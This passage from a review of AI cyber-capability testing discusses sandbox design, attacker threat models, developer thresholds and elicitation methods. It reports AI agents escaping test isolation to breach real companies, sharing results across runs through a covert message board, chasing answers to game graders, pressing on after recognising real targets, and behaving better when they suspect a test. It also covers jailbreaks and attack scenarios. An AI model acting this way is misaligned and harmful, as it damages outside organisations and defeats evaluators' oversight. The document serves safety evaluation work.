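An explicit prohibition would therefore probably have helped a lot, but not enough to rely on. With 25 samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% is too high for an agent with access to real people's systems. The experiment may understate the effect of a rule, because it put the rule in a summary of past work, while evaluators normally put rules in the main instructions.

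Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is lower than the 100% that Järviniemi and colleagues found, but the two teams used different set-ups.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour was specific to this incident. They gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target and a history of failed attempts, and recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

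| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The risk of giving an agent open access varies a lot by model, so evaluators can't assume that a set-up that was safe with one model will be safe with the next. The low rates are also less reassuring than they look. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were in an alignment test (a test of whether they act as their developers intend), and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where an attack was easier.

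GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included a correct statement that the responses to its actions were fabricated. It might behave differently on a network it took to be real.

### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

AISI intended its agents to have internet access, but OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have it when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in the same month. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, where it could install software through a package service that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, as evaluators usually do in capability tests.

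The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a flag. The agents got around the restrictions, reached the internet and set up a message board where they shared discoveries across separate runs. An internal research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two companies' accounts of the damage are consistent. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked it to OpenAI's own test. According to Kumari, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had accessed limited internal datasets and service credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its own agents as the source. It says they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

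OpenAI names looking up answers as a main cause. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, and some looked for solutions in outside companies' systems.

Most of the agents already had the flag, because they could work it out from ExploitGym's published code without exploiting the program. But the published grader also checks that the agent used the intended flaw, so the agents kept looking for a genuine solution, in some cases for days. OpenAI's internal grader did not check this, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

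After this, a correct flag was no longer evidence that the model could exploit the program. The agent might have worked out the flag from public code or received help from another run, and OpenAI's grader could not distinguish either case from a real exploit. The intrusion was much stronger evidence of attacking ability, since it succeeded against a real company's defences. But it doesn't give a success rate, because it was one event in which many agents pooled their work from a starting position that no evaluator had chosen.

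OpenAI's later checks also suggest that the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. With them in place, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. Evaluators who want to measure capability can't add all of these protections, because some may also stop the model from attempting the task. Monitoring is easier to add, because a monitor that only watches doesn't restrict what the agent can do inside the test. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

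### Tests connected by mistake

Other tests that were supposed to be offline had a working connection because of a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access.

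That false statement probably made matters worse, because an agent that believes it has good reason to treat every machine it can reach as part of the exercise. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how the models in the first three cases responded to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped on its own.

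Establishing how often this had happened was also difficult. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a set of runs with internet access that contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Kumari reports a similar incident at Meta, where an outside tester's error gave the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and the model altered a real website's database.

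### What happens to the score

Open internet access can raise a score when the agent finds a published answer, but it can also lower it. Mythos 5's 34-hour attempt on the open-source project could not have worked, and it used time and tokens that the agent would have had to use on the range if the network had been closed. Evaluators therefore can't treat a score with internet access as an upper estimate of the model's skill.

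Communication between runs is a less obvious problem. The usual confidence intervals for s assume that runs are independent. In both the AISI and OpenAI incidents, agents left material online or on a shared service that other agents used. If one agent solves a task and leaves the solution where nine others find it, the evaluator sees ten successes in ten runs. The usual formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100%, even though only one agent solved the task unaided. The other nine had more information than the evaluator intended and benefited from work that didn't count against their own budgets.

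Deleting the affected runs doesn't fully correct the score, because agents may be more likely to look for shortcuts on tasks they find hard, as OpenAI's did, which would leave too many easy successes. Counting every rule-breaking run as a failure could make the score too low, because some of those agents might have solved the task properly without the shortcut. Reporting both scores would at least show how much the choice changes the result. If 20 of 100 runs broke the rules and 40 of the other 80 succeeded, the score would be 50% with the rule-breaking runs deleted and 40% with them counted as failures.

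### Between an open connection and none

Evaluators can supply much of what agents use the internet for without connecting them to all of it. The main options differ in what they take away and what can still go wrong:

| Network design | What the agent loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Nothing | It finds answers, contacts strangers or leaves notes for other runs |
| List of permitted sites | Tools and information on other sites | A permitted site holds the answer or accepts messages |
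| Stored copy of web pages | Recent pages and working online services | The copy includes the answer |
| Local software mirror | Documentation and search | The mirror has a flaw, or its packages reveal the answer |
| Isolation with tools preinstalled | Anything the evaluator did not install | A useful tool is missing, or the isolation is faulty |

CAISI's programming tests are now fully offline, while its cyber tests allow package installation and access to a list of permitted sites. This division is sensible given what its agents did. Most of their legitimate internet use was installing packages, but on the programming tasks o3 had used a package manager to fetch a newer version of the library it was supposed to fix. A mirror with only versions from before the fix would also have prevented this.

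A list of permitted sites is more flexible, but it's hard to draw up for security work. GitHub hosts many of the tools an attacker would want. It also hosts published solutions and the projects of real people, including the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted. Letting agents download from such a site but not post to it would protect people better than full access, but they could still find answers there.

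A local mirror avoids contact with strangers but adds another piece of software for the agent to attack. OpenAI's isolation failed at its package service, which also gave the agents a shared place to leave messages. A mirror is safer if the evaluator fills it in advance, so it needs no outside connection, and gives each run its own copy.

OpenAI has since moved to stored web pages for training its most advanced models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of saved material that agents can browse, and reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for most evaluation too. Stored pages would suit a test in which agents need to read documentation, but not one that depends on using live services. A simulator that invents the missing responses may not convince the agent, as GPT-6 Astra's reaction to AISI's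 simulator showed.

Full isolation can be difficult to achieve. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that a configuration error let an OpenAI model reach the web on 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then had its models try to break out of the new environment and fixed the real vulnerabilities they found. The article also says that complete isolation isn't yet feasible, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

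The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, and to rehearse shutting down a test. In effect, the evaluator needs a second threat model in which the agent is the attacker and the test environment is the target.

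For most capability tests, a prepared machine with a local mirror seems the best starting point, because it keeps the most common legitimate use of the internet and removes most of the danger. The main drawback is that the agent might fail because a tool is missing. The evaluator can check this by looking through the record for failed downloads, adding whatever a real attacker could have obtained, and running the test again.

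## Which attacker is a test meant to represent, and how do evaluators justify the choice?

What a real attacker could have obtained depends on who the attacker is. RAND, a US research organisation, ranks attackers on a five-level scale. The lowest level is one amateur with several days and up to $1,000 to spend. The middle level is a criminal syndicate with up to ten people and $1 million. The highest level is a state that can put up to 1,000 people and $1 billion into a single operation.

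### Five attackers and the tests that fit them

Evaluators mostly have one of five attackers in mind. The conditions below follow from what each attacker could plausibly get, although no standard prescribes them:

| Attacker | Interface | Starting access | Human help | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice using a public product | The product as sold, such as a coding assistant with a shell | Public information about the target | A person without security training | On |
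| Skilled criminal | Full machine access, attack tools and a custom scaffold | Outside the network, perhaps with a stolen password | An expert who steps in when the agent is stuck | On, with serious attempts to get around them, or off for an open-weight model |
| State team | The best available scaffold, possibly with a retrained model | Outside, or inside through earlier operations | A team of specialists | Off |
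| Company insider | The tools the company gives its staff | An ordinary staff account | An employee who knows the company | On |
| AI system without an operator | The tools and permissions of its normal work | Wherever its owner has deployed it | None | Training unchanged, with the owner's monitoring running |

A novice attacker relies on the product for expertise, so if the evaluator writes a better scaffold or adds hints to the prompt, the test represents someone more skilled. The safeguards should stay on, but a realistic test includes some published jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), because a novice can copy them.

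A skilled criminal can get past safeguards, but it takes time. Safeguards matter much less if the model has open weights, because the criminal can run it without the developer's filters. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that further training on harmful examples can undo a model's refusals.

A state team may be able to break into the target without any AI, so the agent's success rate is a poor measure of what the team gains. A better measure is how many more targets the same staff could attack with the agent.

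An insider starts with information that outsiders have to discover. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a classification of attack skills, therefore separates reconnaissance by outsiders from reconnaissance by insiders. An outsider learns about the network from its internet-facing machines and public sources, while an insider might begin with configuration files or recorded network traffic and have to decide what to look for next. A model could be good at one kind of reconnaissance and poor at the other.

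With the fifth attacker, nobody has told the system to attack anything. The chance of harm therefore depends on whether the system would try:

P(harm) = P(attempting an attack) × P(success given an attempt)

A cyber-capability evaluation normally instructs the agent to attack, so the probability that it tries is close to 1. The score therefore estimates only the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. Measuring how likely the agent is to attack without being told to requires a test that gives it another task but leaves an attack possible.

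### From a scenario to a test

The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 report describes how a developer can choose tests based on the attacks it is worried about. The developer states its assumptions, names the most severe scenarios, works out what currently limits attackers, and then chooses tests that check whether AI removes those limits. An invented scenario, in which criminals lock a regional hospital's records and demand payment, illustrates these steps.

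Suppose the developer assumes the attackers are two people who can program but have never broken into a company. They have $10,000, a few weeks and an ordinary subscription to an AI coding assistant. The hospital installs updates late and has a small security team. Bribing staff is out of scope.

To find severe scenarios, the Forum suggests studying past disasters such as NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. Developers can also survey experts or hold workshops. Each scenario should specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact, such as two weeks without records or appointments.

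The developer then looks for the bottleneck, the stage that stops most attackers of this kind. Suppose the pair have a 50% chance of getting a staff member's password, then a 2% chance of using that account to take control of the network, and then a 50% chance of disabling the backups. The whole attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5% of the time. An AI model that guaranteed success at the first stage would raise this only to 1%, while one that raised the middle stage to 40% would raise it to 10%.

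The test should therefore concentrate on the middle stage. It could use a cyber range with a hospital's typical defences, where the attack starts from an ordinary staff account. People with the pair's level of skill would operate the agent, which would be the commercial product with its safeguards on. A second group would attempt the same range without the product, because the Forum recommends asking whether a model does significantly better than other available resources.

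The Forum lists five abilities to check in this way: planning attacks, discovering new zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, escalating privileges, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. The suitable method depends on the attacker. A controlled trial with human participants can measure how much a model helps novices, while a cyber range can measure what an agent does alone. Capture-the-flag tasks cover individual skills but not the whole attack.

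The main advantage of this method is that a reader can trace each test condition to an assumption and dispute it. The method can still lead to the wrong test. If the hospital's real weakness is a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who sounds convincing, a test on a range without employees will miss it. The bottleneck can also move. Once AI has raised the middle stage to 40%, no stage stands out as the bottleneck, and the next evaluation has to cover the whole attack. The Forum advises developers to update their threat models as evidence arrives about how criminals use AI.

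### How company thresholds choose the attacker

AI developers' safety policies contain thresholds, levels of capability at which stronger precautions apply. A threshold fixes part of the threat model before anyone designs a test. The Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026, and they imply quite different attackers:

| Developer | What the model can do at the threshold | Attacker |
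|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give material help in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified |
| Meta (first of three thresholds) | Take over a well-protected, corporate-scale network automatically | Not specified |
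| Microsoft (High) | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Someone with low to medium skill |
| Microsoft (Critical) | Help exploit major vulnerabilities, or enable new strategies against hardened targets | A low-skilled person for the first, a well-resourced expert for the second |

The Forum observes that such policies generally overlook highly skilled, well-funded groups, even though these groups could do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception.

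A test score alone does not satisfy Google DeepMind's wording. A simple estimate of the added harm is N × Δs × H, where N is the number of attackers using the model, Δs is how much it raises each one's chance of success, and H is the damage per successful attack. A thousand novices who each gain 1 percentage point and would do $10 million of damage if they succeeded add $100 million of expected harm. Ten expert teams that each gain 10 points and would do $100 million of damage add the same amount. Evaluators can measure Δs but must get N and H from other sources. The Forum considers it an open question how to compare a small benefit to many attackers with a large benefit to one.

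OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches one of them, High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically or by finding and using, without human labour, flaws that matter in real attacks.

To qualify as Critical, a model must either work unaided to exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" across many hardened critical systems, or carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

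Neither of OpenAI's thresholds, High and Critical, mentions the attacker's skill. High mainly concerns what currently stops attackers from running more operations. Critical concerns the model's independence and the difficulty of the attacks, so a model could give novices a great deal of help with simple attacks without reaching it.

The policy's definition of severe harm also narrows the choice of scenario. The Preparedness Framework defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, sets a lower threshold that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The hospital scenario probably wouldn't meet the first definition unless the attackers hit many hospitals at once, but it could conceivably meet the second.

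On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, after further tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the designation for the released model two days later.

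The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then judged them sufficient. It also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. The two conditions for Critical had not changed when OpenAI made the September designation.

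Anthropic has moved away from a cyber threshold. The Forum's January list gives the company's threshold as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a table of four capability thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research.

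Anthropic says this policy covers only catastrophic risks and that its usage policy and other work address further concerns, so the missing row doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores cyber misuse. But because the table has no cyber threshold, no test result can show that a Claude model has crossed one. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that are meant to explain how a model's capabilities, the threat models and the company's precautions relate, so evaluators have to look there for the attacker a test should represent.

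### What access a threshold test needs

To show that a model meets a threshold, evaluators need a test in which the agent succeeds with no more advantages than the threshold allows. Showing that the model does not meet it requires a test in which the agent fails despite having every advantage that the attacker would have.

| Condition | To show that the model meets the threshold | To show that it does not |
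|---|---|---|
| Interface and budget | Anything the attacker could have | The best the attacker could have |
| Starting access | No better than the attacker's | At least as good as the attacker's |
| Target's defences | At least as strong as the wording requires | No stronger than the wording requires |
| Safeguards | On or off | Off, if the attacker could get around them |

Success through a narrow interface can therefore prove that a model meets a threshold, as long as the tools don't perform the decisive steps for it. If the model fails, it might still meet the threshold for an attacker with access to a whole machine.

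OpenAI's rules for its own tests mostly follow the right-hand column. Its evaluations should approximate what the adversary in the threat model could get out of the system. Evaluators should therefore use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, evaluators should also retrain the model as an attacker might. Not everyone agrees that every test should give the agent all these advantages.

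Even with ideal access, proving that a model can't do something takes many runs. A model that fails 10 times in 10 could have a true success rate as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker with many targets might be satisfied with a 1% success rate, and showing that the rate is below that takes about 370 failures in a row.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly accounts for this uncertainty by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This explains why it tightened controls on Astra in early August, before concluding that the model was Critical.

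The September conclusion is based on successes, including Astra's exploits against a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular's separate tests had more mixed results. In FrontierCyber, a set of tasks on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group.

One of Astra's successes was a zero-day in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox. By the conditions in the table, this success is not evidence about hardened targets, because the defences were weaker than OpenAI's wording requires. The failures in the hardest group don't show that Astra falls short of Critical either, because the wording requires success against many hardened systems, not all.

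A range without defenders also can't test stealth. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three cyber tiers, and the second and third closely match High and Critical. Its examples for the second tier include long, stealthy campaigns and consistently avoiding discovery. Irregular's smaller evasion tasks provide some evidence on stealth. Astra's average success rate on them was 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its large gains in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities don't seem to extend to avoiding detection, at least on these tasks.

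The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also OpenAI's public summary of its safety practices under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for models that the EU's AI Act covers. Regulators and other readers of such a summary need to know whether a developer tested for realistic misuse, expected use, or both.

For cyberattacks, these two aims can lead to different tests. A test meant to match a skilled criminal could use a model that never refuses, with full machine access and a custom scaffold, while a test meant to match expected use could give the model only the three functions of a company's document assistant. A developer would need to run both to learn what a criminal could do with the model and what the assistant might do inside a company.

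### A novice with an agent

Most of the thresholds that mention an attacker's skill concern people with little or moderate expertise, but tests of agents working alone don't include such people. RAND has run studies with and without human participants. Its first study gave novices and more technical users eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag challenges with the help of leading AI models from August 2025, which they used as chatbots. The AI made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

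*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RAND researchers tried the same challenges again with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They gave it simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and otherwise intervened only occasionally, when a program hung. The agent solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

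The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible, since the prompts required no expertise, but the second test included no novices. It measured how the agent performed with an operator who intervened little and knew when to step in. A real novice might choose the wrong folder, misread a warning, or interrupt an agent that was making progress.

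The comparison also can't show what caused the improvement. Between the two studies, the models improved, the interface changed from a chatbot to an agent that runs its own commands, and the participants changed. The interface probably explains a good part of the difference, because people using a chatbot have to carry out its suggestions and report the results accurately. To isolate its effect, RAND would have to test novices with the 2026 models both as chatbots and as agents.

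In at least one case, a model also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about real attacks, because an agent could do the same on a system whose owner had not fully cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. But the second model started with better access than the first, so an attacker starting from nothing would need more time and money than it did.

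Testing a novice with an agent differs from testing the agent alone because the result also depends on how the person uses the agent and how well they would have done without it. Suppose an agent solves 90% of a set of tasks by itself, novices solve 2% without it, and 80% of novices manage to install and direct it properly. If the other novices gain nothing, novices with the agent solve a little over 72% of the tasks, an uplift of about 70 percentage points. Security professionals might solve 85% without the agent and 95% with it, an uplift of 10 points, although the agent's own score is still 90%.

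An agent can also do better with a person's help than it did on the test. Even a novice can open an account, pay for a service or answer a phone call, and any of these might let a stuck agent continue. Such help is seldom useful on a capture-the-flag task, but it could determine whether a real attack succeeds.

Safeguards are another difference. Claude Code was a public product, and any protections it had did not prevent the attacks. But capture-the-flag challenges are a normal part of security training, so there is good reason for a safety filter to allow them. The same product might refuse to help a novice attack a named hospital, so the results for these puzzles may overstate how much help a novice would get with a crime.

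### An AI system as the attacker

The threat model changes again if no person is directing the attack. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that evaluators and governments should prepare for this case. It defines such agents as AI systems that can run multi-stage campaigns by themselves, at the level of state-affiliated groups or the best criminal groups.

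A human operator normally limits a cyberattack by choosing its target, paying for its servers and deciding when it ends. Ee and colleagues argue that operators could lose control of a highly autonomous agent because of faulty goals, sabotage by an adversary or unpredictable interactions among many agents. The agent would then be an attacker in its own right. Even simple malware has spread far beyond its intended targets, and an agent that could adapt would be harder to stop.

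Most cyber ranges test only part of what such an attacker would need to do. Besides breaking into networks, it would have to set up servers, obtain money and computing power, coordinate its copies, avoid detection and shutdown, and keep improving its methods. Zero Energy is strong evidence about breaking further into a network once inside, but AISI supplied the machine, the computing power and the goal.

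The incidents of July 2026 support the first half of the argument, since the agents attacked outside organisations while pursuing other tasks, and nobody at AISI or OpenAI had asked them to. The incidents are much weaker evidence that an agent could survive without an operator, because the agents were running on their evaluators' computers and AISI ended its runs by switching them off. Ee and colleagues also consider loss of control unlikely for the first agents of this kind, because a rogue agent would have to sustain itself while others tried to shut it down.

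OpenAI's framework reflects this uncertainty. It lists the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown as a subject for research but sets no threshold for it. However, it requires safeguards against a misaligned model if the model reaches the High cyber level and OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. One reason is that a model able to get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to detect every other risk. In that scenario, the model is an attacker that starts inside the developer's systems, and the developer is the target. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems describes a similar insider, an AI system that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets.

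To test whether its models would make such an attempt, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and added tempting routes into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, tried to use those routes in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

In AISI's simulated challenges, Astra attempted an attack more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (32% of runs against 7%), though it usually recognised the simulation. The two tests also differed in what might prompt an attack. In an update to the system card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Whether a model attempts an attack therefore depends on the test conditions as much as whether it succeeds, and evaluators need to measure how often it does so in the setting where they plan to deploy it.

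## Should a test give the agent the strongest access or only what the attacker would have?

Some evaluators want every test of a powerful model to use the best scaffold, a very large budget and no safeguards. Others want the test to match a particular attacker's conditions, because a high score under conditions no attacker will have is poor evidence of danger. Developers use both kinds of result to decide whether to release a model, so the choice of access can change that decision.

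### The case for maximum access

An evaluator usually settles on one scaffold, while attackers can keep changing theirs and copying each other's. Once somebody publishes a good scaffold, people who couldn't have written it can download it. The choice of scaffold can make a large difference to the results. A developer that tested Claude Sonnet 4 with only a shell would have seen it succeed on 3 of Incalmo's 40 networks instead of 37.

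Safeguards can also fail after a test. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing before the model's June release found no universal jailbreak (a single method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique still prompted US export controls within weeks. Anthropic's new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

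A determined attacker can try many times, though. If each try had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The real chance is probably lower, because similar requests tend to fail together and the developer can close the attacker's account.

A third argument is that a model that fails under weak conditions may still have the ability. GPT-4o originally solved up to 40% of InterCode CTF, a set of beginner-level puzzles. Another team raised this to 92% by working on the agent for five weeks. The first score was accurate for its set-up but less than half of what the model could do.

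Evaluators call even their best results a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI says this is because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving after the test. A limited token budget can also understate capability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. An average run at the higher limit cost only about $10, so many attackers could afford to spend more.

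AISI later estimated that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a human expert an hour and billions for one that takes a week, The Decoder reports. A test limit of 100 million tokens would therefore stop the agent before it could finish the longest attacks, however capable the model was.

### An attacker who improves the agent

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could gain by working on the agent. Their gain of more than 40% took eight GPU-hours, or hours of work by one graphics processor, and cost less than $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a mid-sized open-weight model. The attacker had no expert advice or stronger model to learn from, only the knowledge of whether each attempt had worked. There were five ways to use the computing time:

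- repeated attempts, starting again until one succeeds;
- longer attempts, with more rounds before the agent has to start again;
- prompt refinement, where the model reads its last failed attempt and writes advice for the next one;
- self-training, where the attacker retrains the model on its own successful attempts;
- workflow refinement, where the model rewrites the scaffold's procedure and the attacker keeps the version that does best on practice tasks.

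The researchers used 90 puzzles from InterCode CTF, 54 for practice and 36 for the test. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the original agent solved an average of 58% of the test puzzles. The improved agent's solve rate was more than 40% higher in relative terms, or at least 81%. Prompt refinement was the most effective method. The budget covered either 15 rounds of prompt refinement or 33 ordinary attempts.

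Much of this gain comes from repeated attempts. The 58% is the share of puzzles solved in a single attempt, while the higher figure is the share solved in at least one of several attempts. If every puzzle had a 58% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the total to 1 − 0.42^2, or 82%, a relative gain of 42%. Some puzzles are much harder than others, so a gain that large takes more attempts, but the agent could still pass the 40% mark without becoming more skilled.

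Attackers gained less on targets that they could not reset, because they had to improve the agent beforehand. Allowing more than 40 rounds brought no further gain. Self-training worked with only 33 successful examples, but it used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours available. Longer training made the agent's attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of repeating them.

Evaluators can't use the 40% figure to correct other scores, because it comes from one small model, now old, on 36 puzzles written for school students. Wei and colleagues also used the test puzzles themselves to pick each method's best result, which makes the gains look somewhat larger. A model that already solves nearly every puzzle can't improve that much.

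However, a real attacker could add a web browser or have a person study the failures, and Wei and colleagues allowed neither. Their experiment is good evidence that a cheap procedure requiring little expertise can beat a fixed set-up. They recommend that evaluators at least increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising.

### Asking many teams to try

An evaluator's own scaffold may simply be bad. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, tried to reduce this problem by inviting outside teams to compete. Their organisation, Palisade Research, ran AI tracks at two hacking competitions in March 2025 and offered $7,500 in prizes:

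| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Teams registered | 403 | 8,129 |
| Challenges | 20, in cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs | 62, of many kinds |
| Challenges that needed no outside machine | All | About a third |
| Best agent (CAI) | 19 solved, 20th place | 20 solved, 859th place |
| Palisade's version of Claude Code | 19 solved, 21st place | 5 solved, 2,496th place |

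Palisade set the difficulty of the first competition so that its own older agent would solve about half the challenges. That agent solved 14 of 20, and four of the seven agents solved 19. An evaluation using only the older agent would have underestimated what AI could do.

The results don't show that much effort was necessary. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their agent, while another entrant spent 17 hours and solved the same number of challenges. Palisade's Claude Code entry was the ordinary product with instructions for this type of puzzle. However, the competition had only 20 challenges, which was too few to distinguish between the best agents.

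Claude Code's poor result in the second competition is a good example of a misleading failure. Palisade had not designed the scaffold to communicate with outside machines, so Claude Code could not solve roughly 41 of the 62 challenges. But it solved only 5 of the other 21 or so, so the missing connection wasn't its only problem.

CAI's 859th place also understates its ability. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cybersecurity AI* that it stopped competing after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, while human teams continued for days. The same developers report that CAI won a competition with 155 teams later in 2025.

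How independently CAI worked is less certain. Petrov and Volkov describe the first competition as a contest for fully autonomous agents, but *CAI* (2025), by the agent's developers, calls the entry "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision.

An open competition may also miss the best private agents. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI for offensive security, and none accepted. The best score from many teams is therefore still a lower bound on what AI agents can do, though a better one than a single team's score.

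### Capability and risk

The argument for realistic access starts from the difference between what a model can do and how much harm it is likely to cause. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a danger, estimating how often it will happen and estimating its consequences. A capability score covers the first part and some of the second. Whether attackers adopt a tool also depends on how much money it saves, how many victims it lets them reach, how easy it is to use and whether it helps them avoid detection.

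Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone could produce fluent fraudulent emails, yet phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre did not increase notably in 2023. An industry group recorded a sudden fall in phishing that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Difficulty writing emails was probably not the main limit on these criminals, although Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

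They then studied attackers who ask an ordinary chatbot for help with single steps. They wrote 100 requests in neutral technical language, as well as versions that made the malicious purpose clear:

| Model | Complied when the purpose was clear | Complied with the neutral request | Answered the neutral request correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% | 52% |
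| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate despite the high compliance rates. They thought the chatbots made known techniques faster to learn but did not enable new kinds of attack or let a complete novice carry out a whole attack. This rating is a judgement, since they had no data on how many criminals used the models or what those criminals achieved. The requests also left out initial access and lateral movement.

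Their view of what models can do is out of date. In early 2025 they wrote that agents often needed custom scaffolds that took great skill to build. By 2026, RAND researchers could solve a set of hacking challenges with a commercial coding agent and simple prompts.

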